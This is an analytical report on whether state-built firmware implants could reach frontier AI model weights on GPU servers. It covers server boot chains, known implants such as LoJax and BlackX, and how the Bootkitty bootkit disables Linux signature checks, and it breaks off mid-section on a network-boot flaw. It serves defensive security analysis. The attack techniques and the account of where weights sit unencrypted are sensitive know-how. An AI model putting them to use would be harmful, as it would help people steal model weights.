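# Whether state firmware implants threaten GPU servers that hold frontier model weights

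## The servers, the attacker and the argument

Firmware is software stored on a device's own chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. A laptop contains several pieces of firmware, and a large server contains dozens, because its network cards, drives and even power supplies each run their own. A firmware implant is malicious code that an attacker has put in one of these programs. Rebooting the machine, replacing its disks or reinstalling its operating system does not remove the implant, because none of these rewrites the chip that holds it. Researchers have attributed several implants to states and found most of them on Windows desktops and laptops.

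An AI model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that encode what the model can do. A frontier model is at least as capable as any other of its time. A thief who copied its weights could run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Developers run these models on servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that perform most AI computation. These servers run Linux, contain a separate management computer and often have hardware that checks their firmware, so an implant written for a Windows laptop would not run on them unmodified. Whether states could still use firmware to reach the weights depends on how the servers start, where the weights sit inside them, and how much effort a state would spend.

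### Inside an eight-GPU server

The DGX B300, which NVIDIA sells for both training and running models, is a convenient example. Its host, the conventional computer that runs the operating system (a version of Ubuntu Linux), has two Intel processors and 2 terabytes of memory, expandable to 4. Eight GPUs sit on a separate tray, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 2.3 terabytes. Dedicated switch chips carry data between them. Eight network cards, wired directly to the GPUs, link the server to other servers at 800 gigabits per second each. Two more cards connect it to the storage and management networks. NVIDIA calls these two data processing units (DPUs) because they contain processors that can run their own operating system. Two drives hold the server's operating system, and eight larger ones, totalling about 31 terabytes, cache data.

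GPUs, network cards and drives use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the host's memory without going through its processors. DMA makes the machine fast, but it could also let a corrupted network card read anything in the host's memory. The IOMMU is the hardware that guards against this by limiting which parts of host memory each device can reach. The operating system sets those limits, so the IOMMU protects the host only if they are strict.

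A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board that lets administrators control power, console and firmware remotely. Laptops rarely have anything like it. The BMC has its own processor, firmware and network port, and it runs whenever the server has electricity, even when the host is off. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies in NVIDIA's DGX B300 work, the host cannot start but the BMC still does. According to NVIDIA's manual, an administrator can use the BMC from a web browser to watch the server's screen, type at its keyboard, cut the power, present a remote disk image as a local drive, and update firmware. An intruder with the BMC's password could do the same, and NVIDIA advises owners to put the BMC on an isolated management network.

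Nearly every part named so far runs firmware that its owner can update. The August 2026 list in NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has 21 entries. Fifteen cover the motherboard and the parts around it, including the BMC, the host's start-up firmware, the DPUs, the drives and the power supplies. The other six cover the GPU tray, including the GPUs, the switch chips, the fast network cards and a second management controller. An attacker would value some of these more than others, because the host's start-up firmware, the GPUs and the network cards all work right beside the data in memory, whereas power-supply firmware has no direct path to it.

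According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, administrators can install new firmware remotely, through a management interface called Redfish, or from the host's operating system. An attacker who had taken control of either could try to install an implant the same way. But for the preceding model, the DGX B200, NVIDIA's *Security* describes a signature check that keeps unsigned firmware from reaching the chips. To place an implant on such a machine, an attacker therefore needs a flaw in the check, a stolen signing key, or physical access to the hardware.

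### From power-on to a running system

The BMC boots from its own flash chip as soon as the server has electricity, while the host stays off until somebody presses the power button or sends the command remotely. On the DGX B300, the BMC and the host's start-up firmware each have a companion chip that acts as a hardware root of trust, meaning a chip or circuit, trusted by design, that checks or records the first firmware to run. Supermicro, another server maker, uses the term to cover checking firmware at start-up, checking updates, restoring a good copy automatically, and preventing a return to older versions, which may contain known flaws.

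When the host powers on, its processors run firmware that follows the UEFI standard. This firmware prepares the memory, finds the attached devices, selects a boot source and hands control to the operating system. The boot source is normally a local drive, but an administrator can choose a network source or a virtual disk supplied through the BMC.

At this handover, the UEFI feature Secure Boot allows only boot programs with accepted signatures to run. On most Linux servers, the UEFI firmware checks a small program called shim. Shim checks GRUB, the boot loader, and another signature check covers the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Owners can leave Secure Boot off, and some machines arrive with it off. Lenovo's *Secure Boot Configuration* gives "disabled" as the default, though it was written for an edge computer, not a GPU server. Even when it is on, Secure Boot cannot verify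 the UEFI firmware, because that firmware performs the check.

Alongside the checking, many machines keep a record of what ran. NVIDIA documents the procedure for the Linux-based software on its network switches, which start through the same sequence of UEFI, shim, GRUB and kernel. Each stage computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the next stage before starting it, and adds the hash to a register in a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a chip that stores keys and records of this kind. Adding works by the rule

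new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two inputs are joined end to end. Since the old value goes into every new one, a program that runs later cannot erase the trace of one that ran earlier. The record blocks nothing by itself. It becomes useful through attestation, a signed report of what firmware and software a machine has loaded, which another machine checks before trusting it. NVIDIA also offers attestation for individual network cards and DPUs, as it explains in NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

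The record is vulnerable at its start. On NVIDIA's switches, the UEFI firmware takes its own fingerprint at power-on. Malicious firmware could record the fingerprint of a clean copy instead, and everything recorded afterwards would look normal. Both the checks and the record therefore depend on something that acts before the UEFI firmware, which is why a hardware root of trust is needed.

The GPUs have their own start-up sequence, which the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes for recent NVIDIA models. A security processor inside the GPU boots and verifies itself. The Linux driver then sends it the memory address of further GPU firmware, along with the signatures, and the security processor authenticates that firmware before running it. An attacker who controls Linux can therefore choose which firmware to offer the GPU, but that firmware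 still needs a valid signature to run.

### Why Linux cannot reliably see beneath itself

Persistence is the ability of malicious code to remain on a machine after its owner has tried to clean it. Ordinary malware sits on a drive, so an administrator can remove it by wiping the drive and reinstalling the system. An implant in the BMC's flash chip, or in the chip that holds the UEFI firmware, survives this and can reinfect the machine at the next boot.

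Finding the implant from inside Linux is difficult partly because the UEFI firmware runs before Linux, supplies its memory map, and can leave code behind in a processor mode that Linux cannot inspect. A security program can read the firmware chip and compare its contents with the maker's original, but an implant with enough control can interfere with the reading. The BMC, the GPUs and the network cards are hard to check for a different reason. They have their own processors and memory, and most of the information Linux can get about them comes from their own firmware. If somebody has replaced the BMC's firmware, Linux receives whatever version number the replacement supplies.

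Comparing the chip's contents with the original firmware will still catch an implant that does nothing to hide, and plenty of malware is careless. But a clean result obtained from inside Linux is weak evidence that the firmware is intact. Stronger evidence comes from a root of trust that acted before the suspect firmware ran, or from a technician who reads the chip with separate equipment.

### Where the weights are readable

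Developers can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but they have to decrypt them for use because no processor or GPU can run a frontier model on encrypted weights at a useful speed.

RAND, an American research organisation, assumed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that frontier models need terabytes of storage and will keep growing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and would fit in the GPU memory of a single DGX B300. Developers spread bigger models, and most training runs, over many servers, so an implant on one server might reach only some of the weights.

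A server typically loads the weights from shared storage. In a large cluster, they travel over a storage network, which NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes as separate from the network the GPUs use to exchange results. The server may keep a copy on its cache drives. NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives* explains that these drives encrypt their own contents and that an administrator can lock them with an authentication key. An unlocked drive decrypts whatever the host reads, so this encryption protects the weights if someone steals the drive, but not against malicious code on the running server. NVIDIA's tool for locking the cache drives does not cover the drives that hold the operating system. NVIDIA offers encryption of the root file system, which contains the operating system's own files, as an option at first start-up.

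The weights normally pass from the drive or the network into host memory, where they are unencrypted. If software decrypted them, the key is in host memory too. The weights then move to the GPUs by DMA and stay unencrypted in GPU memory for as long as the model runs, which can be weeks for a popular service. Some systems move data from a network card straight into GPU memory, so the weights never enter host memory, but the network card handles them directly.

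Confidential computing changes this somewhat. It uses hardware isolation and encryption meant to keep data secret from the machine's own operator, operating system and much of its firmware. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose that weights arrive encrypted and become readable only inside the GPU. They judge that current products fall short of this. On Blackwell, the GPU generation in the DGX B300, memory isolation depends on both the GPU and a protected environment in the host's processor, so the weights on the GPU are only as safe as that environment. The makers of such products also exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider.

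### The attacker

Almost every later judgement depends on how much skill and money a defender should expect the attacker to have. RAND sorted hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity", and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applied the same classes to the theft of research ideas.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
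| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
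| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, not countries. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful they prioritize above all others. From here on, "top-tier attacker" means an OC5 operation. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an attacker in almost the same way and add that it draws on infrastructure and access built up over decades. They expect it to take an interest in AI companies close to automating AI research, because models with that ability would affect the balance of power between states.

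Each class has a matching security level. SL5 (Security Level 5) is protection that could "plausibly" defeat a top-tier attacker, while RAND's definition of SL4 calls for a system that can "likely" thwart most OC4 operations. The highest level is therefore defined with less certainty than the one below it.

The sums and headcounts are conventions for discussion, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much more about what attackers in OC1 to OC3 can do than about the two highest classes. Many of those with a national security background told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't test that claim, but if it is true, a shortage of known cases is poor evidence of safety. RAND's point about cost is easier to check by reasoning. A state that has already developed a tool for earlier operations pays only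 to adapt it, so estimates of the cost of building an attack from scratch overstate the obstacle.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that state firmware implants seriously threaten frontier weights needs five things to be true.

1. Leading states can build firmware implants and place them on targets of their choice. If they could not, the danger would be theoretical, and defenders could concentrate on ordinary intrusions.
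2. The techniques work on GPU servers. If they worked only on Windows personal computers, a state could still put an implant on an engineer's laptop and collect passwords, but the servers themselves would face no added danger from firmware.
3. Roots of trust and attestation do not reliably stop or reveal the implants. If they did, protection would mostly be a matter of buying machines that have them, switching them on and acting on the results.
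4. A firmware foothold yields usable weights and a way to get them out. Using stolen weights is the lesser difficulty: RAND names only two further requirements, computing power and the model's architecture, and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. Carrying terabytes out of a guarded data centre is harder. If the foothold did not lead to a complete copy outside, an implant could still serve for spying or sabotage, and the best investment against theft would be to guard the exits.
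5. A state would choose this route over easier ones. RAND counted 38 ways of getting closer to the weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. If the easier ones sufficed, developers should close those before spending heavily on firmware.

The attacker needs only one component, but all of these statements must hold for it. The server has 21 kinds of firmware, which favours the attacker. A power supply whose firmware nobody checks would satisfy the statement about roots of trust but not the one about reaching the weights. A GPU holds the weights in readable form, but its firmware must pass a signature check at every start. Evidence of a weak component therefore supports the argument only if that component also gives access to the weights.

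The choice between firmware and easier routes is also less clear-cut than the last premise implies. RAND's list has no separate entry for firmware implants, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real operations usually combine several methods. A state might bribe a technician or steal an administrator's password to install an implant, then use the implant to keep access after the technician has left or the password has changed.

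## What known state implants show about capability

The first premise is that leading states can build firmware implants and place them on targets of their choice. Most public evidence for this comes from antivirus companies, which occasionally find an implant on a customer's computer and publish an analysis. The Slovak company ESET (2018) reported LoJax, the first UEFI implant found in use. The Russian company Kaspersky analysed the other four cases in the table, although the Chinese company Qihoo360 had described an early variant of CosmicStrand in 2017.

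| Name | Found or first reported | Attribution and confidence | Machine and operating system | Access needed first | Where the code lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoJax | 2018 | Sednit, a group linked to Russian military intelligence; high | Windows computers with weak or misconfigured flash protection | Administrator rights in Windows | Flash chip |
| MosaicRegressor | 2020 | A Chinese-speaking group; tentative | Windows computers | Not established | Flash chip |
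| MoonBounce | 2021 | APT41, a group linked to the Chinese state; considerable | Windows computer | Not established, probably remote | Flash chip |
| CosmicStrand | 2017, then 2022 | An unknown Chinese-speaking group | Windows computers with certain Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards | Not established | Flash chip |
| BlackX | 2026 | APT41; medium | Fully updated Windows computers with Secure Boot on | Administrator rights in Windows | Disk |

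The attributions differ in quality. ESET tied LoJax to Sednit because some of the servers controlling it had earlier controlled another Sednit tool, and its victims usually had other Sednit malware on their machines. For MoonBounce, Kaspersky relied on similar overlaps in network infrastructure and methods, and Computer Weekly's *MoonBounce firmware bootkit shows advances in malicious implants* quotes Kaspersky's researchers as having "considerable confidence" in the attribution. CosmicStrand and MosaicRegressor are weaker evidence of what states can do. Security Affairs' *CosmicStrand, a new sophisticated UEFI firmware rootkit linked to China* attributes the rootkit only to an unknown Chinese-speaking actor, and a group's language does not show that it works for a government.

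In LoJax and BlackX, the two cases where analysts could establish the order of events, the attackers already controlled Windows and used the firmware implant to keep their access. The LoJax operators used three tools. One listed the computer's low-level settings, because the protections on the flash chip vary from model to model. Another saved a copy of the firmware. The last added a malicious module to that copy and wrote it back, exploiting a known flaw in older chipsets if the chip's write protection was on. At each start, the module put ordinary spyware on the Windows drive and made sure it ran. *LoJax*, ESET's technical paper on the campaign (Boutin and Vachon, 2018), confirmed at least one successful installation.

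Much of this work was borrowed. LoJax resembles Computrace, an anti-theft program that many laptop makers build into their firmware so that it survives reinstallation of the operating system. MosaicRegressor reused parts of VectorEDK, whose source code, according to Kaspersky, leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian seller of surveillance tools. BlackX imitates a criminal product. A state does not need a top-tier operation to put code into the firmware of a poorly protected computer.

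### Code on the disk and code in the flash chip

BlackX sits in the EFI system partition, a small area of the disk from which the UEFI firmware loads boot programs. ilSoftware.it's *Windows aggiornato ma ancora vulnerabile* points out that such code can control start-up without residing in the firmware. BlackX can survive a reinstallation of Windows if the installer leaves that partition unchanged, but replacing the disk removes it. Security firms often use "bootkit" for malware in either place. Here it means only code on the disk, so BlackX is a bootkit and the other four are firmware implants. Removing any of those four means rewriting the flash chip with a clean image made for that exact motherboard, or replacing the board.

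Bootkits and firmware implants also face different defences. A bootkit has to get past Secure Boot, but LoJax ran from the flash chip before that check. ESET corrected its advice in October 2018 to say that Secure Boot does not protect against LoJax. A hardware root of trust does protect against it, and Intel has offered one, Boot Guard, since 2013. ESET concluded that a computer with Boot Guard properly configured would not have started after the infection. Defeating Secure Boot with a bootkit is therefore not evidence that an attacker can defeat a hardware root of trust.

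### BlackX

In early 2026, attackers used the BlackX bootkit against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) compares it to BlackLotus, a bootkit that criminals had been selling since 2022. Kaspersky links the campaign to APT41 with medium confidence, according to a company statement in CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» обнаружила кибератаки на диппредставительства в Центральной Азии* (2026). The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that the intruders broke into the networks by an unspecified method and obtained administrator rights before installing the bootkit.

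Baton Drop is a flaw in old versions of the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. Microsoft fixed it in January 2022, but the old boot managers still had valid Microsoft signatures, so UEFI firmware kept accepting them. An attacker with administrator rights could put an old boot manager back on an updated computer and exploit the flaw at the next start.

To close this gap, Microsoft had to revoke the certificate behind those signatures. It added a replacement in May 2023 and in 2024 offered a way to revoke the old one, according to UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows*. Windows updates do not trigger the revocation, so an administrator has to activate it by hand. Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026) notes that doing so before the new certificate is in place can leave a computer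 unable to start. The old certificate expired on 19 October 2026, but the firmware trusts it until somebody adds it to a list of forbidden signatures. All the victims ran fully updated Windows, but their administrators had not activated the revocation. Microsoft has not announced a date for revoking the certificate automatically.

After bypassing Secure Boot, BlackX registers its own keys, so the computer accepts the attackers' boot programs from then on. It also loads a driver into the Windows kernel to shut down security software. Some of the driver's routines run only if it detects Kaspersky or Avast products, and anyone who tries to open the bootkit's files gets the Windows calculator instead, according to TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop*. The attackers meant to follow this with spyware that takes commands through Google Drive, OneDrive or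 Yandex Disk, but Kaspersky says its software blocked the attempt to disable it and stopped the attack before that stage. The company could not have seen what happened on computers without its products.

BlackX is better evidence of what attackers consider good enough than of the most they can do. It contains code from BlackLotus, a bootkit that cost $5,000, according to ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023). Part of the BlackLotus source code leaked in July 2023, but BlackX includes parts that were not in the leak, so Kaspersky's researchers think the attackers either reverse-engineered BlackLotus or bought the full code.

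If both attributions are right, the group that had an implant in a flash chip in 2021 used a copied bootkit in 2026. Improved firmware protection may have made the flash chip less attractive, or a less advanced tool may have been enough. Kaspersky's researchers suspect that the attackers counted on few organisations having activated the revocation, which fits the second explanation better but does not rule out the first.

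### Server implants in an NSA catalogue

All five cases involve Windows, and none of them shows whether states build such tools for servers. A leaked catalogue of surveillance tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), published by the German magazine Der Spiegel in December 2013, shows that at least one state has. The catalogue's pages date from about 2008, and two of them describe implants in the start-up firmware of named server models.

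The DEITYBOUNCE page lists four Dell PowerEdge models and particular versions of their BIOS, the older type of start-up firmware that UEFI replaced. The implant was stored in the BIOS and installed further spyware when the server powered on. Operators could install the implant remotely or by intercepting the server on its way to the customer. It supported Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, and the page lists it as released and deployed.

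IRONCHEF targeted a single HP server model, the ProLiant DL380 G5. Besides altering the BIOS, the NSA had to open the server and fit a small radio device inside, again by intercepting the delivery. If the owner later removed the agency's spyware, operators could use IRONCHEF to get back in, find out why it was gone, and reinstall it. The page describes the tool as ready for delivery, which doesn't mean anyone had used it.

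The NSA has never confirmed the catalogue pages, but specialists generally accept them as genuine. If they are, one leading state had developed firmware implants for named server models by 2008. Another entry, SWAP, lists Linux among the systems it supports, so the work was not limited to Windows. The entries are a supplier's descriptions of its own products, and they do not show how reliably the tools worked or whom the agency used them against. They also do not cover current machines. The Dell and HP servers had no equivalent of the signature checks and hardware roots of trust on a DGX B300, so an operator who could write to the chip had little else to overcome.

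### Does "found on desktops" mean "limited to desktops"?

The lack of known server cases is evidence that states have not used implants in the host firmware of servers only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. Let *d* be the probability that, if states had used such implants, a security firm would by now have found and published a case. The absence of a published case multiplies the odds that states have used them by 1 − *d*. A starting probability of 50% falls to 47% if *d* is 10%, and to 9% if *d* is 90%.

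The NSA catalogue suggests that security firms rarely found state firmware implants, at least in its time. It describes DEITYBOUNCE as deployed, yet no security firm is publicly known to have found it on a customer's server. Published finds on servers have been outside the host firmware, notably iLOBleed, an implant in the management controllers of HP servers. Published finds in host firmware have been on Windows desktops and laptops. This may be because attackers had little interest in servers, security firms were not looking there, or the techniques did not work there.

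The known campaigns targeted personal computers partly because they pursued diplomats and officers, who keep their correspondence there. *First Sednit UEFI rootkit unveiled*, a set of ESET slides from 35C3, lists only a few organisations hit by LoJax, all of them military or diplomatic. States also attack servers. Gentech News covers PassiveNeuron, an espionage campaign that Kaspersky observed between December 2024 and August 2025 on Windows servers in Asia, Africa and Latin America. A Kaspersky researcher said the campaign "stands out" for its focus on servers, which implies that most campaigns he sees focus elsewhere. But a state that wanted frontier weights would have to target GPU servers, whatever its spies had pursued before.

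Where detection tools are installed probably explains more. Kaspersky discovered MoonBounce with a firmware scanner that, according to Computer Weekly, many other security companies lack. When MosaicRegressor was the latest known case, Semyon Rogachev, a malware analyst at the security firm Group-IB, wrote that security vendors had detected such threats on their own only twice. Vendors learn about implants mostly from computers that run their products, and these are unlikely to include Linux GPU clusters.

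An implant can go unnoticed even after it has been described publicly. Qihoo360 described CosmicStrand in 2017, but most Western firms paid no attention until Kaspersky analyzed it five years later, according to Packet Storm's *Discovery Of New UEFI Rootkit Exposes An Ugly Truth*. Attackers had been using the implant since late 2016, according to *CosmicStrand sophisticated firmware rootkit allows durable persistence*, a Kaspersky press release carried by Zawya.

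Known implants also have technical limits. A CosmicStrand analysis copied on ccinfo.nl describes how the implant waits for the Windows kernel to start, takes control when the kernel calls a particular function, and uses other Windows functions to load the next piece of code. This code would have to be rewritten to work on Linux. The hardware and BIOS version also matter. The flaw that LoJax exploited exists only in older chipsets, CosmicStrand was found on boards related to one desktop chipset, and DEITYBOUNCE required listed versions of the BIOS.

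These limits apply to particular tools, and a well-funded state can write new tools. Students in South Korea built Bootkitty, a Linux bootkit, which suggests that the operating system alone is a modest obstacle. A working hardware root of trust would be a more serious obstacle, because it would reject altered firmware whichever operating system the attacker had targeted.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

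The most direct test of the sensor explanation is to read the flash chips of many Linux servers with separate equipment and compare the contents with the manufacturers' original firmware. Finding implants would mean that the earlier lack of reports came from a failure to look. Finding none in a random sample of *n* servers would put the true share below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, provided that the check would recognise an implant. For a sample of 3,000, that is fewer than one server in a thousand.

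This is only partly reassuring, because states choose their victims. Even if only one server in ten thousand has an implant, it could be the one that holds the weights. Servers from organisations that a state is known to have broken into would be more informative than a random sample. If investigators read the firmware of every machine in such a network and found implants on the laptops but none on the servers, uneven detection could not explain the difference. The attackers would have either chosen not to implant the servers or been unable to.

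Traces of failed attempts could help show whether attackers were unable to implant firmware or didn't need to. The LoJax operators collected details of a computer's flash protection before trying to write to the chip. If investigators found a similar tool on a server, along with signs of a rejected write, they would have evidence that the attackers wanted to implant firmware but couldn't. If the attackers had administrator rights for months and never examined the firmware, they probably didn't need it. A newly leaked implant for a current server with its root of trust switched on would be strong evidence that attackers can compromise such servers, much stronger than another catalogue page about hardware from 2008.

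### How much unseen capability to assume

RAND reports that many top-level attacks never become public, which is a reason to consider a wider range of possible state capabilities. But this does not show that any particular attack defenders fear is possible. If every missing case counted as a sign of stealth, no observation could lower the estimate of what states can do.

Secrecy also fails sometimes. The NSA catalogue leaked, and in 2015 Kaspersky exposed the Equation Group, a team widely linked to the NSA that had rewritten hard disk firmware. If states had routinely defeated hardware roots of trust on servers for a decade, one might expect some public trace by now, such as a leaked manual or an implant on a discarded machine. This argument is weaker against a few tightly held operations, which would matter most for frontier weights.

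The work of adapting implants to different hardware also limits attackers. An implant that works on one motherboard may fail on another, and a firmware update can break it. Even a top-tier attacker with 1,000 experts must choose which motherboards to study. That choice is easier for GPU servers than for office computers, because a large cluster contains thousands of nearly identical machines, and an implant developed for one server model could work on all of them. The buyer of such a cluster may also be a valuable enough target to justify the effort.

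States have put implants in the flash chips of Windows computers, and the NSA had apparently built them for servers by 2008. Leading states can therefore probably do the same to a modern server whose firmware protection is missing or misconfigured, once they have administrator rights or physical access. For such machines, the first premise is well supported. None of these cases shows an implant succeeding against a server with a correctly configured hardware root of trust, and the LoJax analysis suggests that this defence would have stopped that implant. "Targets of their choice" is therefore a stronger claim than the public record supports.

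## Whether UEFI implants carry over to Linux servers

The UEFI implants described so far delivered Windows spyware, so a state that wanted one for a Linux GPU server would have to rebuild the parts that depend on the operating system. An implant has to get into the flash chip, run when the machine starts, survive the handover to the operating system, and deliver a payload, the code that does the spying. The operating system matters mainly in the last two stages.

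| Stage | What depends on Windows | What depends on the board | What depends on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into flash | The tool that issues the write commands | Write protection, chipset, layout of the firmware | The need for administrator rights or physical access |
| Running at boot | Nothing | Firmware version, checks on the firmware itself | Code that follows the UEFI standard |
| Surviving the handover | Changes to the Windows boot manager and kernel, or files put on the Windows drive | Little | Code left in a processor mode outside the operating system |
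| Delivering the payload | The spyware | Little | Reading memory without the operating system's help |

### Before the operating system starts

LoJax's installation tools were Windows programs, but the write protection they had to overcome came from the chipset and the firmware. An intruder with root, the administrator account on Linux, faces the same protection and needs only a tool that runs on Linux.

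Eclypsium, an American firmware security company, found that this protection can be weak on machines that don't run Windows. It examined three models of Palo Alto Networks firewall, which run a Linux-based system. TechTarget's *Eclypsium finds security issues in Palo Alto Networks NGFWs* lists poor access control on the flash chip among the problems, along with several well-known flaws in the UEFI firmware. None of these weaknesses depended on Windows. Other researchers had already shown that attackers could gain root on such firewalls by combining two software flaws. But Eclypsium found no implants, and a firewall built from commodity parts may be less well protected than a GPU server.

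The firmware starts a malicious module in the flash chip as it would any other module. The UEFI standard defines how modules start and how they reach the disk or network, so an attacker can reuse much of an implant's code on different boards. Boards from different brands also share much of their firmware code. *Attacking (pre)EFI Ecosystem*, an analysis by the firmware security company Binarly, estimates that a hardware maker's own code is only about 5–7% of the firmware on its machines. The rest comes from Intel or AMD and from specialist suppliers such as AMI, Phoenix and Insyde. When researchers found a flaw in Intel's shared code in 2021, Dell, HP, Lenovo and NVIDIA all had to publish advisories.

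Firmware differences between boards can still stop an implant from working. The attacker has to fit the module into a particular firmware image and get past any check on that image, and a mistake may leave the machine unable to start. This work is specific to the board, so a state would have to do it for a Windows server too.

### The handover to Linux

Most of the UEFI firmware stops running when the operating system takes control, so an implant must leave code behind. LoJax put files on the Windows drive. A Linux version would need to handle a different file system, and it could not add files to an encrypted one until the server unlocked it. CosmicStrand instead followed the start-up sequence in memory and altered the Windows kernel. A Linux equivalent would have to follow shim, GRUB and the kernel.

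A third option is System Management Mode, the processor mode that Linux cannot inspect. Binarly describes how an attacker who runs code early enough in the boot process could place a payload there. The payload could stay in memory without altering Linux, but it would have to find where Linux stores whatever the attacker wants, which again ties it to particular kernels.

The best public evidence on altering Linux during start-up is Bootkitty, which students in South Korea built. Somebody uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware, in November 2024, and ESET identified it as the first UEFI bootkit for Linux. The publicly known UEFI bootkits before it all targeted Windows. They include a demonstration in 2012, the first two that researchers found in use, both in 2021, and BlackLotus in 2023.

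Bootkitty sits on the disk where shim expects to find GRUB. When shim starts it, Bootkitty disables the firmware's signature checks in memory, loads the real GRUB from a backup copy, and alters it so that it no longer verifies the files it opens. As soon as the Linux kernel is decompressed, Bootkitty changes it to accept modules, the add-on programs that run with the kernel's full privileges, without a valid signature. It also makes the first process that Linux starts load two files supplied by the attacker.

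Requiring signed kernel modules is a real obstacle to an intruder who has only root, because the kernel can refuse to load a malicious one. It does much less to stop code that runs before the kernel, because that code can remove the check.

Bootkitty was crude. It worked on only a few versions of Ubuntu because it recognised GRUB and the kernel by fixed byte patterns. It then changed the kernel at fixed positions without checking its version, so on the wrong version it could overwrite unrelated code and crash the machine. Its developers had signed it with their own certificate, so it could not run with Secure Boot on unless an attacker had first made the machine trust that certificate. It printed messages on the screen at every start, and on a typical installation an administrator could remove it by moving the real GRUB back to its original location.

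ESET concluded that Bootkitty was probably a proof of concept, though it said the file might be an early version of real malware. It saw no sign that Bootkitty had been used on its customers' computers. In Help Net Security's *ESET researchers analyze first UEFI bootkit for Linux systems*, Martin Smolár, who analysed Bootkitty, says it posed no real threat to most Linux systems.

Most of these faults came from how Bootkitty was written rather than from targeting Linux. A professional team could check the kernel version, find its targets more flexibly and leave out the messages. Bootkitty therefore shows that the third and fourth stages are feasible on Linux, at least for chosen versions. It doesn't show whether the first stage is feasible, because it never touched the flash chip.

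### Getting a bootkit past Secure Boot

A better-informed attacker could have got around Bootkitty's lack of an accepted signature. In July 2026, ESET (2026) reported 11 old versions of shim that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. Each let an attacker run untrusted code during start-up despite Secure Boot. The attacker could bring a copy to any machine that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' boot programs, whichever operating system it ran. One of the 11 came from Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2, according to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosure of software flaws.

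Microsoft has since revoked them. Windows computers should receive the revocation automatically, whereas Linux machines can get it through a separate firmware update service. A cluster's operator therefore has to make sure it reaches every server. BlackX worked on fully updated Windows computers because their administrators had not activated a similar revocation.

Servers have had Secure Boot flaws too. Cisco told CERT/CC in 2026 that its UCS servers were affected by a variation of a bypass involving the UEFI Shell, a command-line tool that runs before the operating system. Such bypasses matter to an attacker who cannot write to the flash chip and has to use the disk instead. An implant in the flash chip doesn't need them if it can turn off the Secure Boot check from inside the firmware.

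### How clusters differ from office computers

Linux kernels vary more than Windows kernels because each distribution compiles its own, and the operator of a large cluster may compile yet another. An implant that alters the kernel has to fit the version the server runs, and an update can break it. An attacker who already has access can copy the kernel and adapt the implant in advance, but must keep doing so with each update. If the attacker misses one, the implant might crash servers and draw attention.

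Operators also often reinstall servers from a standard operating system image when a machine misbehaves or changes purpose. This makes a firmware implant more useful to an attacker, because ordinary malware would not last long. Some servers load their whole operating system over the network into memory, which leaves no local copy for a LoJax-style implant to modify. An implant that changes the kernel in memory, as Bootkitty did, would work better on these machines.

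A few operators replace much of the supplier's firmware. Coreboot is open-source firmware that prepares the hardware and then passes control to a separate program the operator chooses. LinuxBoot replaces much of the later part of UEFI firmware with a small Linux kernel. An implant that relies on the usual UEFI modules might not start on such a machine, so a state would have to do the extra work of writing another version. The machine still isn't safe, because its firmware sits in a flash chip that somebody has to protect. Open code lets defenders remove features they don't need, but it also lets attackers study what remains.

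### The network-boot flaw of October 2026

Network boot is common in data centres because it lets administrators install or restore a server remotely. Quarkslab, a French security company, says it is popular in computing clusters, which may have hundreds or thousands of machines. Network boot also exposes the firmware to other devices on the network.

In October 2026, TianoCore disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-97631, that could let an attacker run code on a server during this process. It has a severity score of 9.5 out of 10. TianoCore is the open-source community that develops EDK II, and AMI, Insyde and Phoenix base much of their UEFI firmware on that code. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google found the flaw, which had been in EDK II for 16 years. According to Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026), Project Mu, Microsoft's hardened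 version of EDK II, also contains the faulty component.

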